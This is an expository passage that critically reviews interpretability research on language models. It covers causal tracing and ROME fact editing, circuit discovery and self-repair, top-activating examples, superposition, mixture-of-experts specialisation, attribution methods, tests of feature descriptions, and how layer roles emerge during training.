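The best-known attempt to locate a role concerns factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked which parts of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL are responsible for completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times.

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves all its activations.
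2. In the *corrupted run*, random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle" makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the *restored run*, the noise remains, but the researcher puts one saved activation back in its original place.

The *indirect effect* of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream after layer 15 at just the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

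A restored stream includes everything the earlier layers added, so Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect passed through later MLPs. They repeated the restoration while holding the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the stream then no longer helped in the lowest layers, but it helped almost as much as before in higher ones. The MLPs in between had apparently added the missing information. The researchers proposed that middle MLPs recognise a subject and add facts about it, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

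They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact. To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (short for Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP as a lookup table. A vector $k_*$ represents the subject, and $v_*$ is an output that would make the model give a new answer, such as placing the Space Needle in Paris. ROME changes the matrix to

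$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the other vectors that the matrix usually receives. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the role of $C$ is to disturb the other entries as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 test facts, ROME produced the required answer 99.8% of the time.

Successful edits at a layer that tracing picked out don't confirm that the facts are there unless edits elsewhere work less well.

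### The traced layer is a poor guide to editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made that comparison for 652 facts known to GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that the usual methods edit. Yet the editing method ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, the default choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effects and editing success were barely related.

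The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's editing success. Adding the strength of the tracing effect at that layer for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. This small gain may understate the value of tracing, because edits that nearly always succeed leave little variation to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but the tracing results still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

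Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, while editing shows where a change can override it, without concluding that tracing is wrong. Their explanation is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Hase and colleagues find this puzzling because they cite evidence that arbitrarily rearranging layers badly damages a transformer, whereas Meng and colleagues cite evidence that exchanging layers does little harm. Lad and colleagues' experiments suggest that the kind of exchange matters, since swapping neighbouring layers in the middle usually did little damage, but moving the first layer ruined the model.

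More recent work gives further reason to doubt that editing shows where a function is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to pick 16 heads that seemed to represent whether an answer was true. Adding a simple vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This would normally count as strong evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

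They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the random sets often did as well as the chosen ones. For five of 24 single heads picked at random, editing that head alone could make the model about as truthful as fine-tuning across all its layers, and none of the five had scored highly with the probes. A trained edit can evidently create a behaviour in a part of the model that had no special connection with it, much as a powerful probe can learn an answer that the layer does not contain. The result covers one model and one behaviour, but it means that a successful edit should be compared with equally well-trained edits elsewhere.

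How well tracing predicts which layers are best to edit also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in two models that generate text by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds. In LLaDA, layers with larger tracing effects were better to edit (a correlation of 0.98), but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers with larger tracing effects gave better edits in models that take speech as well as text.

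These positive results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because the positive results compare layers using averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing result for one fact helps in editing that fact. Tracing may show roughly which layers are suitable for editing in general without showing where an individual fact is. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing in this way to help choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, and also compares edits at eight candidate ranges of layers.

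The layer a fact is traced to can depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the answer "Paris" to layer 16 for a prompt containing "the Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for one beginning "You can find", and to layer 20 for a third wording. If a fact were stored in one layer, rewording the prompt should not change the traced layer, though three prompts do not establish how common such changes are.

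The Mixtral results also fit poorly with a single store of facts in the middle layers, since middle experts contributed little to naming capitals. The models and methods differ too much for this to refute Meng and colleagues, and their peak at layer 15 is only about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL. Alternatively, a fact may have several sources. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 research which found that factual recall sums the contributions of several independent mechanisms, so each mechanism could have a location even if the fact as a whole did not.

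### Parts that take over from each other

Ablation can also hide a role located in a particular component, because other components can take over when that one is removed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier examples. The first comes from a test called *indirect object identification*, in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should answer "Mary". In GPT-2, attention heads called *name movers* copy the right name to the end of the sentence. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found *backup name movers*, which do little until a researcher removes the main ones and then do much of the copying. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar *hydra effect*, in which another component compensates for the loss of an important head or layer.

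This compensation, or *self-repair*, can make an important head look unimportant in an ablation. Suppose the main head normally adds 3 points to the score for "Mary" and the backup adds 0.5. If the backup adds 3 when the main head is removed, the total falls only from 3.5 to 3, even though the main head supplied 3 points in the normal run.

Self-repair is therefore compatible with the claim that a role has a location in normal use, but not with the stronger claim that only that location can fill it. Shapley values do not fully solve this problem, because they credit a backup for the work it does when other parts are missing, even if it is idle in the intact model.

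### Several circuits for one behaviour

Chen and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond backups. They treated GPT-2 as a network of connections between attention heads and MLPs, and used training to find a small set of connections that was enough to identify the indirect object when all the others were set to zero. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

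The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total. Both produced the right name every time, yet they had only 96 connections in common, or 4.1% of all the connections in either set. Chen and colleagues also found small overlaps, from 5.1% to 11%, on eight other tasks. They explain this by noting that contributions to the stream add up. There are so many possible sets of connections that many will produce nearly the same total, just as different handfuls of coins can be worth the same amount.

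This is good evidence against treating any one discovered circuit as the only circuit for a task, but weaker evidence that the model contains separate circuits that each do the task on their own. When the researchers removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the level of guessing. The second set could not do the task in that network, even though 1,193 of its 1,289 connections remained. It must therefore depend on some of the 96 connections it shares with the first set, or work only when the rest of the network is switched off.

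The 20 circuits that the search found for the task also show signs of a common core. All of them include the same 11 connections, which would almost never happen by chance. Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three connections, running from the input to the first MLP, from there to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, these three gave the right name 86.7% of the time.

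Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. That is well below chance, so the damaged model usually chose the wrong name. When the researchers excluded all three connections from the search, it found no circuit that did the whole task well, but it did find good circuits when they split the task by the order of the names. Together, the three connections seem to matter for handling both orders.

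The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when they only had to choose the right name, but 34% when they had to match the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary. Some of the variety therefore arises because many partial copies of the model can pass an easy test.

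Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which studied the kind of copying that induction heads perform. They gave five Pythia models sequences such as A B C D ... A B C, which the model should continue with D, and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted looked different for common and rare tokens. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

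Repeated searches with the same group of tokens also gave different circuits, so much of the variety came from the search itself. To test whether their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. The method found the difference in six models where ablation had already shown that copying and answering from memory used different components. A role can therefore have a stable core even when the full list of connections changes with every search.

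### Choosing the size of the unit

Smaller units do not necessarily have clearer roles. A circuit for a task should be *consistent*, with the same parts recurring across examples, and *specific*, so that removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties on circuits for six tasks in five models, extracting them first from attention heads and whole MLPs, then from individual MLP neurons.

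Circuits of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across examples of a task but hardly specific to that task. Typically, 88.6% of the circuit for any one example consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, mainly because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which every task needed.

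Removing a neuron circuit, by contrast, hurt its own task far more than other tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit. An MLP is therefore too large a unit to have one role, while a single neuron may take part in a task only for certain inputs. The groups of neurons that Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found are intermediate in size, but nobody has shown that such groups are both specific to one task and consistent across its examples.

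These percentages come from one method of estimating which parts matter. A second method gave circuits of heads and MLPs that were somewhat less consistent and somewhat more specific, with a difference of 5.4 points instead of 0.7. The circuits from the two methods shared only 23% of their parts for the same task. The first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

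## Which inputs drive a given component?

To find out what a component responds to, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the component's activation is highest, and name what these *top-activating examples* have in common. An attention head outputs a vector, so the size of that vector can serve as its activation. However, the name they choose can depend heavily on which texts they used.

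### From examples to a description

Large models have too many components for people to study one by one, so researchers now often have a language model read the examples that activate each one. Much of this work describes *learned features* instead of neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* finds these features by learning to rebuild a model's activation vector from a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero at once. Each number corresponds to one feature.

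In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 short passages with the activating tokens highlighted and asked it what the passages had in common. One feature was active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", which the model described as movement or change, often a return or reversal.

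Descriptions based only on the passages that produced the strongest activations were precise but often didn't fit weaker activations, while those based on passages from the whole range could be too broad to mean much. The corpus also affected how many features were ever active. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active on the original text, compared with only 1% on text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

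### One BERT neuron, several meanings

A pattern in the strongest examples can also be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final-layer vector of the special token that BERT places at the start of each sentence. They called the individual entries in this vector neurons. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on ones about the meanings of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on historical events introduced by a date, and among sentences from novels, on people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

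Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were random or the ones that most strongly activated a neuron or direction. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions in the vector space, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. The samples were small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but they show that a clear pattern is not good evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

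Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but each dataset yields a different group. The researchers recommend testing a proposed meaning on several datasets. Whole layers call for similar caution, since the layers that Kim and colleagues could remove from a model varied with the text and error measure used to choose them.

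### More features than neurons

A neuron may also respond to unrelated inputs because of *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes the idea, citing 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues. Each feature has its own direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons, rather than its own neuron. A large vector space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere with each other very little.

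A small invented example shows how three neurons can store four features.

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River name | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Legal citation | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Closing bracket | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| French word | −1 | −1 | 1 |

To check for a feature, a later layer can multiply the three activations by that feature's row, add the results and divide by 3. If only a river name is present, this gives 1 for river names and −1/3 for each of the other three features, so ignoring negative values recovers the right answer. If a river name and a legal citation are both present, the activations are 2, 0 and 0, which gives 2/3 for each of those features and −2/3 for the other two. If all four features are present, the activations cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

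Neuron 1 is positive for both river names and legal citations. It would look like a river neuron in a corpus with no legal documents and like a legal neuron in a collection of court judgments. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this problem by finding the rows of the table instead of interpreting its columns. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features, so an autoencoder's features are not necessarily the ones the model uses.

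Herbst and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition than ordinary ones. They trained probes to detect 58 properties, such as whether a token was a noun, from one neuron or a handful. The single-neuron probes did better in the mixture-of-experts models. But the comparison favours those models, because the researchers picked each model's best probe from among 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 MLPs in the ordinary model OLMo-7B, and because they tested each expert only on the tokens it received.

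### What reaches an expert and what it does

An accurate description of what activates a component may not reveal its effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active mainly in text about business and competition, but made the model write about war when amplified. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would have suggested alone.

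Mixture-of-experts models make it easier to study a component's inputs separately from its effect on the output. A part called the *router* selects which experts process each token, so a researcher can compare the tokens an expert receives with the tokens its output makes more likely.

Herbst and colleagues did this for OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts. They grouped the vocabulary into $k$ clusters of similar tokens and calculated $P_i$, the proportion of expert $i$'s tokens in each cluster. If $Q$ is the average of these proportions over all the experts in a layer, the specialisation score is

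$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P_i\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i+Q)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms. The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer's average and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. For example, if the layer's tokens are split equally between two clusters and an expert's tokens are all in one of them, the expert scores 0.31.

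*Routing specialisation* applies this formula to the tokens an expert receives. *Functional specialisation* applies it to the tokens that the expert's output promotes most, according to the logit lens. The researchers subtracted the score expected for a random sample of tokens, and they give detailed results for three experts.

| Expert and its apparent role | Routing, 10 clusters | Routing, 5,000 clusters | Functional, 10 clusters | Functional, 5,000 clusters |
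|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17: closing brackets in mathematical formulas | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59: terms from role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60: parts of names, especially Asian and African ones | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

Expert 17 receives many kinds of tokens but mostly promotes closing brackets and similar symbols. Expert 60 receives a fairly narrow set of word fragments but promotes varied ones. A list of the tokens each expert receives would therefore be a much better guide to expert 60 than to expert 17.

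Herbst and colleagues say that experts like 17 may receive tokens from any subject. The routing score cannot show this, because it counts tokens without their context. Expert 59 mostly receives common words such as "and" and "of", but its strongest examples come from discussions of games. The router uses the residual stream, which carries information about the surrounding text, so it can route "and" differently in a rulebook than in a novel.

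In OLMoE, routing specialisation rose in the early layers and again in the middle ones, while functional specialisation rose sharply in the late layers. Part of the late rise may come from the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers. The late scores were also much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence that late experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects. This is weak evidence, because merging clusters can never increase the score, and finer clusters therefore tend to give higher scores whatever the experts do. One of the ten broad clusters consists of word stems, so the broad clusters aren't necessarily subjects either.

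The researchers also tested 30 experts on sentences written to match their descriptions. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word, but OLMoE uses only eight experts per token in each layer, so any expert that made the word more likely at all would be in the top eight. More informatively, in 80% of cases an expert received no tokens from sentences written for other experts. This supports the descriptions of when the experts are used, but removing the experts would be a better test of what they do.

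### Tracing one prediction to its input

Top-activating examples show what a component responds to across many texts. *Input attribution* estimates how much each part of one text contributed to a particular output or to a component's activation. The simplest methods use the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in the input. The gradient can miss a contribution. For example, if the output is $F(x)=\min(x,1)$ and the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though lowering the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

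*Integrated gradients* avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. With a baseline of 1, the attribution is 0. The attributions for all parts of the input add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, so they explain how the output differs from its value at the baseline, and changing the baseline can change the explanation.

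Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used a related method called AttnLRP to explain why models preferred a wrong token to a right one. AttnLRP passes a score backwards through the network, with special rules for each operation. In one example, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B was asked to write without commas but wrote one where "and" would have been acceptable. Across 60 failures, hiding the input tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest always stopped the wrong token from being the model's first choice, and took 1.7 tokens on average. Ranking tokens by plain gradients instead took 3.7 on average and worked in 96.7% of cases. AttnLRP's ranking therefore identifies tokens that matter to the error, though removing an error doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

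For 23 failures of Qwen3-0.6B that the input tokens alone did not explain, Tan and colleagues also divided the score at the last token, layer by layer, into three parts:

- the contribution of the first token, to which attention heads often attend regardless of its meaning
- the contribution of the other tokens, or context
- the remainder, which they call *self bias*.

Self bias made up about 73% of the sum of self bias and context up to layer 8, and about half in the middle and late layers. The size of the first token's contribution relative to that sum rose from about 15% in the early layers to between 27% and 36% in later ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that early layers establish biases, middle layers integrate context and late layers amplify biases.

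The shares don't establish these roles. The shares for self bias and context add up to 100% by definition, so the fall in one and the rise in the other are the same finding. Both are about half in the middle and late layers, so there is little sign that context matters most in the middle. The researchers also didn't measure self bias directly, but treated it as the remainder. That remainder includes whatever the last token's own vector carried up from the layer below, which may be context that attention moved there earlier. It also includes the contributions of weak connections that they removed to simplify the analysis.

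Tan and colleagues also suggest correcting errors in the last six to eight layers, where the three parts changed most. But the average total score grew from 0.66 at the input to 18.85 at the final layer, so the largest changes would tend to come late even if the balance between the parts stayed the same. Ablation or patching could test whether those layers determine the answer. All 23 cases are failures of one small model, so the shares might differ when it answers correctly.

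### Testing written descriptions

An accurate description of a component should predict the component's behaviour on new text. In a *detection* test, a language model reads the description and judges which passages activate the component. In a *simulation* test, the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In a *fuzzing* test, some tokens are highlighted and the model judges whether they fit the description.

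In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for ways to pass such tests without using the description. The table includes Chen's results on passages designed to remove one of these shortcuts, and scores from other studies.

| Study | What the descriptions covered | Test | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | Features of Pythia-160M | Detection | 0.655–0.688 across four corpora | 0.5 for guessing |
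| van der Ben and colleagues | Features of Pythia-160M | Simulation | 0.567–0.705 across four corpora | 0 for guessing |
| Chen | 49 features of GPT-2 | Simulation | 0.331 | 0.013 with shuffled descriptions |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Whether new sentences written to fit the description activate the neuron more than neutral ones | 85.6% | About 50% for guessing |
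| Herbst and colleagues | Experts in three models | Detection, with the active tokens highlighted | Above 0.8 for most experts | 0.67 for always answering yes |

The scores use different scales, so they can't be compared directly. In another simulation test, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a score of 43.3 out of 100 for existing descriptions of features in Llama 3.1 8B. The descriptions contain real information about what activates a component, but many are incomplete.

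The test for the experts was also fairly easy. Herbst and colleagues drew the positive examples from the same top 40 passages they used to write the descriptions, though they did not reuse any passage. A description could therefore score well without fitting weaker activations. Some descriptions still failed. One expert's description mentioned verbs of achievement because a few examples contained words such as "defeat" and "dominate". The description scored 0.18 because the expert was also active before ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

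Scores for individual features can be unstable even when their average is steady. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages at random from the same corpus, lasting differences between Pythia's features explained only about 18% of the variation in detection scores and essentially none of the variation in simulation scores. The ten best features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict. These tests may therefore be useful for judging a large set of descriptions, but a single test is weak evidence about an individual feature.

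In stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features, Chen found that most of the activating passages had the strongest token exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered yes whenever the middle token was highlighted reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were highlighted, and the rule's accuracy was 88.0% under a different assumption about them. The language models may not have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a high score on such a test is not enough to show that a description is good.

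*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding design, with separate articles for writing and testing the descriptions. It also includes passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active, so an overly broad description should do worse.

A description can correctly predict which inputs activate a component without capturing the component's effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature while a model wrote text, then asked another model which of three texts matched the feature's description. For one set of Gemma-2 features, the second model chose the right text 49.2% of the time using descriptions based on top-activating examples, and 56.5% using descriptions based on the tokens that each feature promotes. Guessing would score 33%. The token-based descriptions were generally worse, however, at predicting which inputs would activate a feature.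 Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

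## How do different roles arise during training?

A component's role takes shape during training, when gradient descent adjusts every layer at once and the adjustment to each layer depends on what all the others are doing. The inputs that activate the component in the finished network do not explain how it came to respond to them.

### Two weights and one example

A network with only two weights shows what can follow from this. Let its output be $y = w_2 w_1 x$, so that the first layer multiplies the input by $w_1$ and the second multiplies the result by $w_2$. The only training example has an input of 1 and a target of 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_2w_1-1)^2$. The gradients are

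$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1} = (w_2w_1-1)\,w_2 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} = (w_2w_1-1)\,w_1$$

Each layer's gradient has the other layer's weight as a factor. If $w_1$ starts at 0.1 and $w_2$ at 1, the gradients are −0.9 and −0.09, so the first weight initially grows ten times as fast as the second.

The final weights can be calculated exactly for *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The squares of the two weights grow at the same rate, $2w_1w_2(1-w_1w_2)$, so the difference $w_2^2-w_1^2$ stays at its starting value of 0.99. Training stops when the product of the weights reaches 1. The only positive weights that meet both conditions are about 0.79 and 1.27. Other starting weights can split the product differently between the two weights.

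| Starting weights ($w_1$, $w_2$) | Final weights | Change in $w_1$ | Change in $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1 | 0.79, 1.27 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 1, 0.1 | 1.27, 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.32, 0.32 | 1, 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

All three networks train on the same example and go from computing $0.1x$ to computing $x$. But the first layer changes more in one network, the second changes more in another, and both change equally in the third. The data alone therefore do not determine which layer learns from an example, and comparing the network's behaviour before and after training does not show it either.

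These two layers are interchangeable because the order of multiplication makes no difference. The layers of a real network can't be swapped as easily, because only the first receives the raw input and there are nonlinear operations between them. The structure of the data may therefore still cause certain kinds of learning to happen at certain depths.

### Early layers settle first

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared the layers of image classifiers during training with the same layers after training. Their method records each neuron's output on every image in a dataset and keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variation in a layer. It then finds the weighted combinations of directions in one version of the layer that correlate most closely with combinations in the other. The similarity score is the average of these correlations, and rearranging the same information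 among the neurons does not lower it.

In a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR10, the layers near the input approached their final state before the later ones, although the very top layers were an exception. Raghu and colleagues used this to save computation. They stopped training each layer at a time proportional to its depth, so layer 3 of ten would stop after 30% of the training time. This did not harm the networks and seemed to improve their accuracy on new images.

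The order in which layers settle depends partly on how settling is measured. A late layer's activations depend on the weights of every layer below it, so they keep changing until those layers settle, even if the late layer's own weights stopped changing long before. The freezing experiment avoids this problem because it acts on the weights directly. It shows that the later updates to the lower layers were unnecessary.

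Settling late also doesn't mean learning more, since the later layers of Zhang, Bengio and Singer's digit classifier needed hardly any training.

### The layer at which an example is learned

Raghu and colleagues averaged over a whole dataset, but Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, asked at what depth a network settles on its answer for a single image. After each layer, they compared the image's activations with those of the training images and took the most common label among the 30 closest as that layer's vote. An image's *prediction depth* is the first layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer. If the votes at layers 0 to 5 are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and dog, and the final answer is dog, the prediction depth is 3.

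They similarly defined the time at which the network learned an image as the first training step after which the network's answer for that image never changed. On average, images with a low prediction depth were learned earlier. This held for three kinds of network and four datasets.

The similarity between layer depth and training time is clearest for wrongly labelled images. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR10 training images random labels. Early in training, the network classified many of these images by what they showed, and it learned the false labels later. In the finished network, the votes followed the same order through the layers, with the true class doing well in earlier layers and the false label winning in later ones. This suggests that much of the memorising of exceptions happens in the later layers.

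Baldock and colleagues measured the layer at which the trained network's answer becomes stable. In their published abstract, they call this "the layer at which a data point is learned", but it need not be where the example changed the weights. In the two-weight network, the one example changed both layers.

Two of their other results do connect depth to training. The first compares networks that trained on an image with networks that did not. Birds photographed in flight against a blue sky had a low prediction depth when the network had not trained on them, because it misclassified them as airplanes in its early layers. When the network had trained on them, it grouped them with other birds only in late layers. These results are averages over 250 networks with random training sets, so this is good evidence that training on an image can change the depth at which a network settles on an answer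 for it.

The second result shows that the training procedure matters too. Baldock and colleagues trained networks with a different optimiser and a loss that did not reward confidence. These networks separated the training images into classes only in the last layers, while networks given standard training on the same kind of data did so in much earlier layers. The data cannot have caused this difference, but the researchers changed the loss and the optimiser together, so the experiment does not show which was responsible.

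### A specialisation score over training

If layers acquire their roles gradually, a measure of specialisation should change as the network acquires new abilities. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, tracked one such measure in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Rules generate each sequence by starting with one symbol and repeatedly replacing each symbol with several others, which gives the sequence a tree structure like that of a parsed sentence.

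Liu's *specialisation score* is the variance in a layer's attention across different positions and relationships in the tree. It is high if the layer attends differently to tokens in different places in the tree. The table gives the average over all layers and heads for causal models, which use only earlier tokens, and masked models, which use the text on both sides.

| Training steps | Causal models | Masked models | Ability that appeared |
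|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5,000 | Rises from 0.1 to 0.5–0.6 | Rises similarly, slightly later | Recalling training sequences |
| 5,000–15,000 | Fluctuates around 0.5–0.6 | Fluctuates around 0.5–0.6 | Handling new sequences of the same kind |
| 15,000–35,000 | Falls from about 0.6 to 0.5 | Stays at 0.5–0.55 | Handling new combinations of rules |

Liu suggests that specialisation may be necessary for generalisation. The timing only weakly supports this, because nearly all of the increase in specialisation came while the models were memorising, and the causal models learned to handle new combinations while their specialisation score was falling. Liu attributes the fall to the work becoming concentrated in layer 0. Layer 0 did score highest on sequences with unfamiliar symbol frequencies, at 0.51, but on new combinations of familiar rules it scored 0.24, below layer 1 at 0.49.

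In the masked models, the last layer scored highest on both tests. Liu attributes the contrast to the direction of attention, but the training tasks also differed. Besides filling in missing tokens, the masked models were trained to identify the symbol at the root of each tree, and this extra task might encourage the last layer to represent the hierarchy.

The score also does not measure whether the layers have distinct roles, since all six would score highly if they attended to the hierarchy in exactly the same way. As Liu acknowledges, only an intervention could show whether the models generalise because of the attention patterns that the score measures.

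### Heads that start alike and diverge

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked individual attention heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs as it learned to predict text. For each head, they held the rest of the network fixed and sampled slightly different weights for that head, favouring those that kept the loss low. Their coefficient is the average rise in loss,

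$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w)-\ell(w^*)\right]$$

where $w^*$ stands for the trained weights and $w$ for the altered ones, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours a low loss. The coefficient is high when many details of the head's weights matter. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads, had low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many common phrases had high ones.

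The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then separated. The resulting groups matched the types that the researchers had assigned based on the heads' behaviour, such as previous-token heads, induction heads and phrase-memorising heads. However, the theory behind the coefficient assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the coefficients to rank heads correctly, but not to give exact values.

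Previous-token heads formed before induction heads in this model, probably because their gradients are coupled. An induction head depends on the record that a previous-token head writes. Until that record exists, changing the weights that would read it has almost no effect on the loss, just as $w_2$ has a small gradient while $w_1$ is small.

Some heads also changed roles. After 8,500 training steps, several first-layer heads were helping to predict simple phrases. By the end of training, second-layer heads had taken over predicting some of those phrases, and the first-layer heads mainly supplied information to the second layer. One second-layer head matched closing brackets to opening ones, and patching showed that it had come to depend on the first-layer heads when the brackets were nested. A training example may therefore have shaped a head for a role that the head no longer has.

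Wang and colleagues found a finer division when they calculated the coefficients on computer code instead of general text. The model's two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on the training text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Removing that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters. The researchers suggest that code may have influenced it strongly during training. Their measurements show that the head matters more for code. Testing whether code in the training data caused this requires retraining, which other researchers have tried with induction heads.

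The number of attention heads can also affect how they specialise. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studied a simplified mathematical model of attention, varying the number of heads from two to eight while keeping the data the same. It reports that with more heads, some of them moved further from the average direction of the signal in the data.

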